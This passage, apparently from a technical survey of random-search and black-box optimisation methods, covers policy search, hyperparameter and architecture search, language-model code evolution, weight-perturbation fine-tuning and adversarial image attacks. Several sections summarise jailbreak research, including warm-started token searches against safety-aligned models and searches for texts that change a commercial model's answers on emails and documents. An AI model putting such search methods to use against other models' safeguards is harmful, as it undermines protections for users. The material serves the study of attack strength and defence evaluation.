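More complicated methods outperformed random search in some comparisons. After ten million time steps on HalfCheetah, Soft Actor-Critic, which explores actions and reuses old data, had an average maximum reward of about 11,500, compared with 5,024 for random search. Mania and colleagues also tested a small control problem with three state variables and linear dynamics. Estimating the dynamics from data and then calculating the best controller took orders of magnitude fewer samples than their random search method.

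### When to search over weights

Random changes to the weights work best when the policy has few weights and the episodes are long. *Exploration in Action Space* (Vemula, Sun and Bagnell, 2020) compares the number of dimensions that a search over weights and a search over actions have to cover. The first covers as many dimensions as there are weights, while the second covers the number of action variables multiplied by the number of time steps, because it makes a separate random change at each step.

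Walker2d has 17 sensor readings, 6 action variables and episodes of about 1,000 steps, so exploring actions means searching about 6,000 dimensions. Vemula and colleagues give the dimension for exploring a linear policy's parameters as 17, the number of readings. Counting every entry in the policy's matrix gives 102, still far fewer than 6,000.

The comparison reverses for a large network that makes one decision. Vemula and colleagues treated recognising handwritten digits as such a task, with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Their network had 21,840 weights but only ten possible answers. REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method, learned much faster than Mania and colleagues' algorithm because it can calculate how each weight affects the network's output and only has to learn which outputs earn reward.

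For linear regression with *d* weights, Vemula and colleagues prove that exploring weights needs at most order *d*²/*ε*⁴ samples to reach an average error of *ε*, while exploring predictions needs at most order 1/*ε*⁴, whatever the number of weights. Their analysis allows only one evaluation per example. Mania and colleagues reduce the noise by evaluating policies in pairs, so the *d*² factor probably overstates their method's disadvantage.

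A further test varied the episode length in a control task with 100 state variables and one action variable. The theory predicted that exploring weights would overtake REINFORCE at about 100 steps. REINFORCE was consistently better up to 40 steps, and exploring weights needed fewer samples only at 160, where REINFORCE's results varied greatly between seeds. The theory correctly predicted that longer episodes would favour exploring weights, but not exactly where the change would happen. *Contrasting Exploration in Parameter and Action Space* (Vemula, Sun and Bagnell, 2019) gives a fuller analysis and reaches the same conclusion about what each approach depends on.

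### Training settings and architectures

Training a neural network involves choosing settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. Each query is a whole training run, and the objective is usually the trained network's error on data kept out of training. A common method, called grid search, tries every combination of a few chosen values for each setting. In 2012 James Bergstra and Yoshua Bengio argued for blind random sampling instead, because often only a few settings matter and nobody knows in advance which ones.

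Suppose a researcher has nine runs to choose two settings, and only the learning rate affects the result. A three-by-three grid includes only three different learning rates, while nine random points include nine. If the good learning rates form an interval covering one fifth of the range, at least one of the nine random points falls in it 87% of the time. With the grid's three evenly spaced values, the chance is about 67%, assuming the interval is equally likely to be anywhere in the range.

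The difference between grid and random search grows with the number of settings. A grid with three values for each of five settings takes 243 runs but includes only three learning rates, whereas 243 random points include 243 different ones. This is another case of low effective dimension, in which only a few settings matter. Random points spread out along every setting, including those few.

A grid can still beat random search. If the researcher knew that only the learning rate mattered, nine evenly spaced values would be certain to include a good one. If both settings matter and the good region is a square covering a third of each range, a three-by-three grid always hits it, while nine random points miss it 35% of the time. Random search helps when the researcher doesn't know which settings matter, and it remains a baseline for methods that learn from earlier runs, such as Bayesian optimisation.

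The same baseline has done well in *neural architecture search*, which automates the choice of a network's layers and connections. ENAS, a leading method in 2019, trains a controller network to propose architectures. The candidates share the weights of one large network that contains them all, which saves computation.

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, compared ENAS with blind sampling on two standard benchmarks, PTB for predicting text and CIFAR-10 for classifying images. Blind sampling with early stopping, which abandons unpromising training runs, performed at least as well as ENAS on both. They then kept ENAS's weight sharing but chose the architectures at random, which did better still and set a record for architecture search on PTB. ENAS's good results therefore do not show that its controller had learned to propose better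 architectures.

A small study of game-playing agents gave mixed results. Mazyavkina, Moustafa and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing the Neural Architecture of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained every network in one set of 25 architectures and another of 32, so they could look up how well each one performed. Each search method picked three architectures and kept the best after full training. On the game Breakout, ENAS beat random picks in the set of 25 but not in the set of 32, where its average reward was 30.7 against 33.1. Another method, SPOS, reached 39.9 in the set of 32, but rewards varied so much between repeats that the ranking means little. Neither method had a clear advantage on the game Freeway.

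Such small sets leave little room to improve on random picks, since three random picks from 25 architectures have an even chance of including one of the five best. But Mazyavkina and colleagues found that the search methods also did about as well as random picks in larger sets.

### Programs written by language models

Since 2023, researchers have used language models to search for programs. The model writes a program, a computer runs and scores it, and the model is given some of the earlier programs when it writes the next one. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve used this approach, often called *code evolution*, to improve several mathematical bounds. One of the problems it was applied to is packing 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The sum for any valid packing is a lower bound on the best possible sum.

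Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested how much the evolution contributes. They compared three methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems, with a budget of $20 per problem for each method:

- ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system, keeps an archive of programs in several separate populations and chooses which ones to show the model. It produced 500 to 800 generations per problem.
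- Blind random sampling gave the model the same prompt about 2,000 times and kept the best program.
- Sequential conditioned sampling drew 20 programs at a time and added three programs from the previous batch to the next prompt. It chose these at random from the programs that ran successfully, whatever their scores, and started afresh after ten batches.

Neither simple method uses the scores to guide the search, so neither is accept-if-better random search. The table gives the best bound each method found, with AlphaEvolve's published results for reference. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget.

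| Problem | Better if | ShinkaEvolve | Blind sampling | Sequential sampling | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 | 1.505 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8962 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős minimum overlap | Lower | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 | 0.3809 |
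| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1584 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest distance | Lower | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88926 |
| Heilbronn triangles | Higher | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | Higher | 402 | 438 | 438 | 593 |
| Circle packing | Higher | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63586 |

Across nine problems, ShinkaEvolve beat blind sampling on five, tied on two and lost on two. Against sequential sampling, it won on three, tied on two and lost on four. These results support the claim that simple methods are competitive, but not that blind sampling is generally better.

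Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, because each test of all three methods cost more than $70. One run can be misleading, as Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) found in *Evolution or Illusion?* when they ran three other evolutionary systems 40 times each on five tasks. On a task about planning data transfers, the system with the lowest average score across its 40 runs also had the best single run. Gideoni and colleagues did take some care to be fair to ShinkaEvolve, adjusting its settings to improve its results and getting help with the runs from its lead author.

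### A well-informed proposal distribution

Blind sampling from a language model is very different from drawing programs uniformly at random. There are more than 10^2,252 sequences of 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, and almost none of them would run. The model was trained on a vast amount of human-written code, so it mostly produces sensible programs. A program can also contain an optimiser, and Gideoni and colleagues let each program run for up to five minutes. A single random draw may therefore perform thousands of steps of numerical optimisation.

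The prompt changes this proposal distribution. ShinkaEvolve's usual prompt for circle packing includes expert advice, such as using circles of different sizes and paying attention to the corners. In Gideoni and colleagues' tests, ShinkaEvolve found its best known packing in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a prompt that just described the task. The same advice lowered the scores of the simple methods, from 2.632 to 2.626 for blind sampling and from 2.63590 to 2.621 for sequential sampling. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the advice was written to correct ShinkaEvolve's typical mistakes. In their main comparison, they gave every method the prompt without advice.

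Changing the mathematical formulation had a larger effect than changing the search method. In the uncertainty inequality, each program searches for a function built from Hermite polynomials. The original formulation allowed four of these, and searches within it, including AlphaEvolve's, improved the bound only from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues allowed eight and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors. All three methods then improved the bound to 0.3482.

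Restricting a problem also affected the methods almost equally. When no circle could have a radius above 0.1, all three found the same packing, whose radii summed to 2.514. These tests show that the methods often tied because the formulation set a limit that each could reach. That does not explain their results on the kissing-number problem, which is to fit as many spheres as possible around a central one. All three stayed far below the 592 spheres that mathematicians had reached before AlphaEvolve.

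### Where evolution beats sampling

Some later experiments found a clear advantage for evolution. *CODEEVOLVE* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) compared an evolutionary system with a version that repeatedly showed the model the same initial prompt and program. The full system had better average results on all the mathematical problems tested, and was the only version to beat AlphaEvolve at packing 32 circles. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result for programs that allocate a mobile network's capacity. With 64 proposals per run, evolution kept improving the programs, while prompting alone gained little after the first few draws.

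Both comparisons count programs without accounting for the computation used to write them. Evolution usually needs longer prompts because they include earlier programs. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) found that an evolutionary proposal took about six times as many tokens as an independent sample. They compared three evolutionary systems with blind sampling on five tasks, giving each side the same number of tokens and excluding programs that cheated the scorer. Evolution's advantage was 5% or less in 12 of the 15 comparisons, and in one of them blind sampling was marginally ahead.

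The other three comparisons were all on the Heilbronn problem, where evolution won by 23% to 28%. The task is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues attribute the difference to the long series of improvements the problem allows, so that editing a good program keeps producing better ones. Gideoni and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since sequential sampling also had its largest percentage lead over blind sampling on Heilbronn. Evolution's true advantage may be larger on some tasks, because its scores were still rising at the largest budget that Oved and colleagues could compare.

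Most of this advantage may come from revising good programs, which does not require an elaborate evolutionary system. Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, tested accept-if-better random search. Their method has the model generate 64 or 512 edits of the best program so far, and replaces that program if the best edit scores at least as well. The baseline generates the same total number of edits but always starts from the original program.

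The accept-if-better method clearly won on circle packing. One run reached 2.635983085, a record among published methods, after 14 rounds of 512 edits. On Erdős's minimum-overlap problem, it found a better bound than AlphaEvolve did, although the baseline's average was also high. The results for sums and differences of sets did not differ significantly. Beck and colleagues then tested several features of evolutionary systems on the Erdős problem, including separate populations, prompts with several good programs, and a preference for diverse programs. None significantly improved the results, and most made them worse.

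Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, using 40 programming-contest problems. Each method used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 600,000 tokens per problem. Their simplest refinement method is accept-if-better random search with frequent restarts. It writes a program from the problem statement, revises the best version so far using the test results, and starts again after six programs. Their own system, FlashEvolve, usually starts each new attempt from the best program found so far.

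| Method | Programs tested per problem | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement with restarts | 54 | 1,560 |
| FlashEvolve | 41 | 1,542 |
| One long chain of refinement | 36 | 1,458 |
| Blind sampling | 96 | 1,426 |
| ShinkaEvolve, adapted by Xu and colleagues | 27 | 1,402 |

Blind sampling tested the most programs but revised none of them. ShinkaEvolve tested only 27 because it used many of its tokens on prompts that included archived programs. It also gained less from each program. In a related test with twice the tokens, ShinkaEvolve still scored 108 points below FlashEvolve.

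The advantage of refinement over blind sampling varied with the problems and the model. On ten contests held after the model's published knowledge cutoff, blind sampling scored 75.2% and refinement with restarts 73.2%, a difference within the experiment's margin of error. On the original 40 problems, refinement with restarts led by a significant 78 points with GPT-5.2, but by only 25 with Gemini 3 Flash. Xu and colleagues' results conflict with those of Assumpção and colleagues, who found that their full system beat both a simpler evolutionary search and repeated prompting. That study used a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, and different problems, and it did not equalise the number of tokens each method used. Any of these differences could explain the conflict.

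## Where the search starts

On the programming-contest problems, a search that restarted after every six programs scored higher than one that kept refining in a single long run. A long run can use up its budget in an area with nothing better nearby. Every search that makes small changes to its best candidate runs this risk, and the risk depends on where the search starts.

### Flat regions and local optima

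If the objective is the same everywhere around the start, accept-if-better search finds no nearby improvement to accept. This happened in the version of the hidden-string puzzle that scored each guess only as "match" or "no match".

Gradients don't always help with a bad start either. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses an idealised problem in which a model must learn one hidden direction in *d* dimensions. When *d* is large, a random starting direction is almost perpendicular to the hidden one, just as a random step is almost perpendicular to the line to the optimum. The paper proves that as *d* grows, gradient training from such a start makes almost no progress, even with correct labels. A weaker model that has already learned part of the direction ends up doing better than the larger model trained from a random start.

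Steady improvements in score can also lead a search to the wrong answer. Suppose the hidden string has a decoy, which is the same string with all ten bits flipped. A guess now scores either its number of correct bits or its number of wrong bits minus one, whichever is higher. The hidden string scores 10 and the decoy scores 9. A search that flips one bit at a time and accepts only improvements finds the hidden string if it starts with at least five correct bits. If it starts with four or fewer, it reaches the decoy and stays there, because flipping any single bit of the decoy lowers the score. Of the 1,024 possible starts, 638 lead to the hidden string, so a random start succeeds 62% of the time.

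### Restarts

The usual remedy is a restart. If each run succeeds with probability *p*, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of *r* runs succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*r*.

In the decoy puzzle, three runs from random starts give a 95% chance of success and five give 99%. If each run has a 5% chance, ten runs give 40% and 59 give 95%. The odds are the same as for blind draws because each restart picks its starting point blindly.

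This calculation holds only if each run's starting point is drawn separately. If every run in the decoy puzzle starts from the same string with four correct bits, they all fail, however many there are.

The formula also applies to one target at a time, so using a success rate averaged over many targets can be very misleading. Suppose a single run succeeds 40% of the time on half of the targets and never on the other half. The average success rate is 20%, for which the formula predicts 89% success after ten runs, but the true figure is just under 50%.

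This difference was large when Andriushchenko and colleagues tested projected gradient descent on the adversarially trained digit classifier. The table shows the share of images that the classifier still got right, and the share it would have got right after ten runs if every image had been equally hard to attack.

| L2 limit | 1 run | 10 runs, if equally hard | 10 runs, measured | 100 runs, measured |
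|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 79.6% | 10.2% | 67.4% | 59.8% |
| 2.5 | 69.2% | 2.5% | 51.3% | 36.0% |
| 3.0 | 57.6% | 0.4% | 29.8% | 12.7% |

Most images that survived the first run were much harder for this attack than the average image. A single run of Square Attack fooled the classifier on most of them, so they were not necessarily hard for other attacks. Restarts give a search more chances to find a good region, but they don't correct a misleading gradient.

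### Square Attack's stripes

Andriushchenko and colleagues compared Square Attack's vertical stripes with other starting patterns on ResNet-50, keeping the square proposals the same.

| Starting pattern | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 91 | 26 |
| Randomly placed squares | 90 | 20 |
| Horizontal stripes | 83 | 18 |
| Vertical stripes | 73 | 11 |

Starting from vertical stripes instead of noise cut the average number of queries by a fifth and the median by more than half. Luck is unlikely to explain the difference, because when Andriushchenko and colleagues repeated the standard attack with ten random seeds, the average varied by only about two queries and the median by about one.

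The benefit of the stripes depended on the random changes proposed afterwards. When the search changed scattered pixels with independent signs instead of squares, stripes reduced the median from 132 queries to 48, but the average rose slightly, from 393 to 401. The stripes apparently helped on easy images, while the hard ones, which dominate the average, still needed good proposals. An ablation that changes only the start therefore measures its value for only one search. Comparing the contributions of the start and the search requires all four combinations of a good or ordinary start with a good or ordinary search. Here, changing the proposals reduced the average by about 300 queries with either start, while changing the start reduced it by at most 18.

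On VGG-16, the median was a single query, mostly because of where the search started. But this result depends on the generous perturbation limit. When Andriushchenko and colleagues lowered the limit from about 13 brightness steps to 4, the median rose from 1 to 115 on VGG-16 and from 11 to 213 on ResNet-50.

The starting pattern also mattered much less under the L2 norm. With each of four patterns, the attack averaged between 616 and 696 queries on ResNet-50 and failed on fewer than 1% of images.

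### Reusing an earlier solution

Starting a search from the solution to a similar problem is called a *warm start*. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion tested their token search with and without a warm start from an easier request. The warm start raised the attack success rate from 50% to 100% on Llama-2-7B and from 84% to 100% on Gemma-7B, but did not change the final success rate on Llama-3-8B. On an adversarially trained model, the search succeeded on only 12% of requests even with the warm start.

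The search procedure stayed the same, so the improvement on Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B came from the starting point. However, an earlier search on another request produced that starting point, so using it shifted some of the work to that request. The two success rates also don't measure how often the reused solution would have worked without further search.

These models are now several generations old, so their success rates are weak evidence about current systems. In their study of the commercial model Jev, Liu and colleagues review two later studies that also call for caution. One found that adversarial texts transferred poorly and inconsistently among 13 open models, so a solution may be a useful starting point only on the model that produced it. The other got past 12 recent defences, most of which had published attack success rates near zero, so a low published rate may reflect a weak attack.

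Reuse can work well within one model. For each of nine datasets, Liu and colleagues searched for a single text that would change Jev's answers on ten training documents at once. Without further search, these texts changed the answers on 43% of unseen documents, while a separate search of up to 2,000 queries for each document succeeded on 32%. The shared search could use 50,000 queries per dataset, as many as 25 full searches on single documents, so it saves queries only if the attacker has many targets.

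### Six starting texts for one search

Liu and colleagues also ran 28 searches on emails, starting from six different texts. They first tried two starting texts on the same eight emails. Searches from the first succeeded on one email, and searches from the second succeeded on four. With so few searches, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 28% of the time.

They then wrote four more starting texts, modelled on the forms that the first searches had converged on, and tried each on three emails. The weakest text succeeded on none of its emails and the best on all three. The best text looks far better than the original two, which both failed on the two emails that they shared with it. It succeeded on those emails after 193 and 257 queries.

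The comparison is confounded, though, because the later texts already included findings from the first 16 searches, which used roughly 30,000 queries. A fair test would have to count those queries or compare texts written before any search.

Liu and colleagues started all their searches on the nine datasets from the best starting text, which changed none of the held-out answers by itself. On VGG-16, by contrast, the starting pattern was often enough without a search. A starting point can help because it already solves the problem or because it is close to a solution, and testing it without a search shows which.

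### Building a start with beam search

Some optimisers use part of their budget to construct a starting point. ADAPT, the feature-visualisation method of Cardoso and colleagues, uses a *beam search*. It begins with single tokens, extends each sequence with tokens that are likely under the model, keeps the best sequences and repeats. It also inserts tokens in the middle, because a search that can only add to the end can't improve the earlier context. ADAPT runs three of these searches separately and keeps their results in separate groups afterwards, so that one early success doesn't displace the alternatives.

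Cardoso and colleagues chose this design after noticing that GCG, the gradient-guided token search, was sensitive to its starting text. To measure the effect, they took the best and worst of the six starting texts from their main experiment. The best was text the model had generated, and the worst was a string of random tokens. They ran GCG three times from each, on 50 features chosen to include many difficult ones.

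Starting the search from the model-generated text led to a higher activation in 62% of the comparisons. But the gap between the best and worst of three runs from the same starting text was typically 20% of the highest activation that the feature reached on ordinary text, so repeated runs were useful even from a single starting text.

The experiment used only one text of each kind, so it can't show that model-generated starts are better in general. Cardoso and colleagues also chose the two texts based on how they performed on a larger set of features that included these 50, which probably exaggerates the difference. ADAPT's advantage over GCG doesn't show how much beam search helps, because the two methods also differ in how they propose and select changes.

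### Pretrained weights as a starting point

The weights of a pretrained language model may be the most valuable starting point of all. Developers normally improve such a model for a particular task with reinforcement learning, using methods such as PPO and GRPO that follow gradients. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, tried blind random sampling around the pretrained weights instead:

```
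repeat N times:
    w ← pretrained weights + small Gaussian noise
    score the model with weights w on a small set of examples
keep the K best models
answer each new question by majority vote among them
```

With *K* = 50 and equal training computation, this method, called RandOpt, mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies on models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. The samples are independent, so they can all run at once. On a cluster of 200 processors, 2,000 samples took 3.2 minutes.

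When RandOpt started from untrained weights, its accuracy stayed near zero at every model size, as one would expect of random sampling in billions of dimensions. With pretrained models, it failed at 0.1 billion weights, gained little at 0.5 billion, and improved accuracy sharply from about 1.5 billion. Gan and Isola found that the share of random changes that improve a model grows with the model's size. They describe large models as surrounded by a "thicket" of specialists, because the changes that helped most on one task tended to hurt on others.

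Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, repeated the sampling on 18 models, with 300 changes at each of several noise levels. In 12 of the models, they found changes that still helped on new questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On average, though, only a fifth of the 20 best-scoring changes still helped, so many of them had scored well by luck.

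Gröger and colleagues attribute the successes to the width of the region in which a solution works. To measure this width for nine behaviours, such as answering in a particular format, they trained a small adjustment to the model's internal activity and tested how far they could rotate or rescale it before it stopped working. In the eight models where sampling improved any of these behaviours, it succeeded more often when the region was wide. Across all 18 models, sampling succeeded in none of the quarter of cases with the narrowest regions and in 17% of the quarter with the widest.

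Pretraining may also reduce the effective dimension. *Noisy Pairwise-Comparison Random Search for Smooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) measured how many steps zeroth-order methods needed to match ordinary gradient training when fine-tuning language models. These methods needed fewer steps when the effective dimension was lower, even for some models with more weights. Larger models with enough pretraining tend to have lower effective dimensions.

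RandOpt's gain depends on the start and the search together, so it doesn't make sense to credit each with a separate share. Neither the pretrained model alone nor the same search from untrained weights achieves it. From pretrained weights, a very simple search is enough. A start can also leave the search little to improve. In a small experiment on predicting curves, Gan and Isola found that random changes no longer helped a network trained only on straight lines and tested on them, because its predictions were already almost perfect.

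### How much comes from voting

RandOpt also differs from the ordinary use of a model by taking a vote among 50 answers. In Gan and Isola's main comparison, PPO and GRPO had only one answer per question. Voting also helped the other methods, raising PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies to about 79% with one model on Countdown, a task of reaching a target number by arithmetic.

Part of RandOpt's gain was also superficial. For one model on GSM8K, 19.0 percentage points of RandOpt's accuracy came from questions the original model had answered correctly but in the wrong format, and another 12.3 points came from questions the original model had answered incorrectly.

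Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, tested whether the nearby weights mattered. They left the weights unchanged and added a random bias to the score of each token in the vocabulary. Each set of biases makes the model consistently favour some tokens over others. They then selected the best sets and took a vote, as RandOpt does. For a second comparison, they took a vote among randomly sampled answers from the original model, without any selection. The table gives the accuracy of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct with 50 votes.

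| Task | Original model, one answer | Vote, sampled answers | Vote, selected weight changes | Vote, selected token biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6% | 92.1% | 91.7% | 90.7% |
| GSM8K | 87.5% | 89.4% | 89.8% | 91.9% |
| MATH-500 | 63.3% | 77.7% | 80.7% | 81.3% |
| OlympiadBench | 38.0% | 49.8% | 48.3% | 52.5% |
| MBPP (programming) | 64.3% | 74.4% | 76.1% | 73.2% |
| USPTO (chemistry) | 28.6% | 36.3% | 42.6% | 42.7% |

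Voting among ordinary samples, with no search over weights, gave most of the improvement on the first five tasks. Selection added more on the chemistry task, and Dufour and colleagues found it was also important for weaker models, whose unreliable answers can spoil a vote. The chemistry gain should be interpreted with caution, because it came partly from token biases that made the model predict the most common reaction type more often.

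Useful specialists may still exist near the pretrained weights, but RandOpt's accuracy is poor evidence for them, since a method that never changes the weights does about as well. An experiment that varied only the starting point and the optimiser would not have revealed this, because the vote is separate from both.

### When every random change makes the model worse

Evolution strategies can use a group of random changes even when all of them are harmful, whereas blind sampling needs some to be improvements. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) were the first to use evolution strategies to fine-tune all the billions of weights in large language models, and they reported better results than established reinforcement-learning methods. Their version, a form of random-direction gradient estimation, tries a group of random changes, weights each one by how far its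 score is above or below the group's average, and moves a small distance along the weighted sum.

Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, tracked the share of changed models that beat the current one. The share was substantial at the pretrained weights and fell to around zero partway through training, yet the current model kept improving. A search that accepted only improvements, with the same step length, would have rejected nearly every change and stopped there.

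The round bowl shows how this can happen. Every step there adds a penalty equal to its squared length. With a million variables, a distance of 1 from the optimum and a step of 0.1, the step's direction typically changes the score by about 0.0002, while the penalty is 0.01, so almost every step makes the score worse. But random steps in so many dimensions have almost the same length, so their penalties are nearly equal and cancel when the method subtracts the average score. The remaining differences show which steps pointed slightly towards the optimum.

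Combining the steps in a weighted average reduces the error. Dailey and colleagues show that the average keeps the expected movement along the slope, while the sideways movement shrinks by a factor of the square root of the number of steps. Averaging 30 steps reduces the sideways movement by a factor of about 5.5. The method can then take a much shorter step in this better direction, with only a small penalty.

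Dailey and colleagues tested this explanation by fine-tuning a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on small Sudoku puzzles. Using only the best of the 30 random changes, scaled down to the length of a normal update, improved the model but did significantly worse than the weighted average. Making the random changes four or ten times smaller produced more changes that beat the current model, but training progressed much less because noise in the scores hid the small differences. Every run started from the same pretrained weights, so these differences in progress came from the optimiser.

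The same pattern appeared without pretraining. Dailey and colleagues trained a network with 60,000 weights to recognise handwritten digits, starting from random weights. It improved steadily even though the changed networks did worse than the current one for nearly all of the training. This task is far smaller than the language tasks on which RandOpt failed from untrained weights, so the two results are not directly comparable.

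## Query budgets and fair comparison

An evolution strategy that averages 30 random changes per step has taken only one step after 30 queries. Random search that accepts any improvement could have taken up to 30 steps by then, although most would have been in a worse direction than the averaged step. The evolution strategy may nevertheless be ahead after 3,000 queries, so the ranking of the two methods can depend on the query budget.

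### The first 200 queries

Early studies of black-box attacks typically allowed 10,000 queries or more per image. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Bayesian Optimization*, Shukla, Willmott and colleagues (2019) studied attacks limited to 200. Their attack uses Bayesian optimisation to choose coarse patterns of at most 972 numbers, then enlarges them to the size of the image. The table gives attack success rates after 200 queries, with an L∞ limit of 0.05.

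| Attack | ResNet-50 | Inception v3 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 15.2% | 20.3% | 16.4% |
| Bandits | 56.6% | 66.4% | 62.1% |
| Parsimonious | 72.3% | 70.8% | 60.2% |
| Bayesian optimisation | 74.2% | 81.6% | 63.0% |

NES estimates gradients from random directions in batches of 100 queries, so the budget allowed only two batches. Bayesian optimisation led on all three networks, though only narrowly on two. Above 1,000 queries, both Parsimonious and Bandits overtook it.

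The attack's early lead may owe more to its coarse patterns than to how it chooses among them. It begins with five random patterns, and its median on every network was six queries, so at least half of its successes came by the first query that the statistical model chose. Random sampling of the same patterns might have done nearly as well at that stage, but Shukla and colleagues did not include it in their ImageNet comparison. Shukla, Willmott and colleagues later adapted the attack to models that return only the top label. In *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2020), they reported success rates two to ten times those of the best existing attacks, with a tenth to a twentieth of the queries.

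Square Attack did better than Bayesian optimisation even within 200 queries. Andriushchenko and colleagues put its lead at about 20% on each of the three networks. The exact size of the lead is doubtful, because they took the Bayesian results from Shukla and colleagues, who had used a different sample of images. Shukla and colleagues also published a success rate of 81.6% on Inception v3, so Square Attack could not be 20 percentage points ahead there at 200 queries.

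Results taken from earlier papers can be wrong by a wide margin. The published code for Bandits selected the images to attack without standardising their pixel values, although the networks had been trained on standardised images. When Andriushchenko and colleagues fixed this bug and reran the attack, its failure rate on VGG-16 was 2.0%, compared with the 8.4% its designers had reported.

### Plotting success against queries

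The ranking of two attacks can change with the query budget, which a single average doesn't show. On ResNet-50, the corners-only version of DFO-CMA had a median of 20 queries and an average of 417, while SignHunter had a median of 39 and an average of 129. Both attacks succeeded on at least 98.8% of images. An attacker with 20 queries per image would prefer DFO-CMA, and one with several hundred would probably prefer SignHunter.

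A success curve shows, for each number of queries, the share of all cases that the method has solved by then. Cases it never solves count as unsolved in that share. In *COCO*, a guide to benchmarking black-box optimisers, Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016) describe two ways to compare results. A tester can fix the budget and compare the quality reached, or fix a target and compare the queries needed to reach it. They prefer a fixed target because "five times fewer queries" has a clear meaning, whereas halving the error may be easy or very hard, depending on the problem.

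Attacks have a natural target, which is a changed label. In a search for a better mathematical bound, the tester has to choose one. Gideoni and colleagues used the best bound that ShinkaEvolve, the evolutionary program search, had found at each budget, and estimated how likely their simple methods were to match it. For blind sampling, one large sample is enough to draw the whole curve. If *c* of *n* sampled programs match the target, the chance that a random selection of *k* programs includes at least one of them is

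1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. If only 2 of 2,000 programs match, a budget of 100 programs has a 10% chance of success and a budget of 1,000 has a 75% chance. The formula does not work for accept-if-better search, because each of its candidates depends on the earlier ones. There, the tester has to repeat whole runs.

### Budgets built into the algorithm

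Even a full success curve can be unfair to an algorithm whose behaviour depends on its total budget. Square Attack, for example, scales its square-size schedule to the query budget. On a 224-pixel image, a run with a budget of 10,000 queries still uses squares 18 pixels wide at query 500, while a run with a budget of 500 is down to 3 pixels by query 400. The long run's success rate at query 500 therefore doesn't measure how the attack would perform with a budget of 500.

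Yatsura, Metzen and Hein (2021), in *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks*, therefore ran Square Attack separately at each budget. They compared its original schedule with AutoAttack's, which starts with larger squares and shrinks them at fixed times whatever the budget. They also trained a controller to choose the squares during the attack. The table gives the robust accuracy of one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

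| Schedule | 500 queries | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, scaled to the budget | 72.3% | 66.6% | 60.5% | 57.3% |
| AutoAttack, fixed times | 70.6% | 66.5% | 61.2% | 58.5% |
| Learned controller | 66.1% | 62.9% | 58.7% | 56.8% |

AutoAttack's schedule was better than the original at 500 queries but worse at 2,500 and above. The learned controller beat both at every budget, but its lead shrank as the budget grew. Across 16 such classifiers, it beat the better of the two hand-tuned schedules by an average of 4.29 percentage points at 500 queries, 3.87 at 1,000, 1.63 at 2,500 and 0.38 at 5,000.

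The controller consists of two small neural networks. One sets the size of the square from the number of queries used and the share of recent proposals that improved the objective. If many proposals are succeeding, it keeps the squares large for longer. The other samples recently successful colours more often, which in one test were mainly black and white. On a classifier that Yatsura and colleagues examined more closely, replacing the better hand-tuned schedule with the size controller alone reduced robust accuracy at 500 queries from 80.0% to 76.9%. Adding the colour controller gave no further reduction at that budget and less than one percentage point at larger ones.

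The controller was trained on a single classifier, using its gradients, and then worked on other classifiers without their gradients. Training took ten passes over 1,000 images, with 1,000 queries per image in each pass, or ten million evaluations of a local model. An attacker with many targets can spread that computation over all of them.

The learned schedule was not always better. On an undefended Inception v3, it left 1.3% of images correctly classified after 5,000 queries, compared with 1.0% for the original schedule, a difference of about three images. Some of its larger advantages may also reflect poor tuning of the original schedule. For adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, Yatsura and colleagues gave the original schedule the 5% starting squares its designers had chosen for undefended networks. On these classifiers, AutoAttack's schedule had better average results than the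 original at all four budgets.

### When methods fail on different cases

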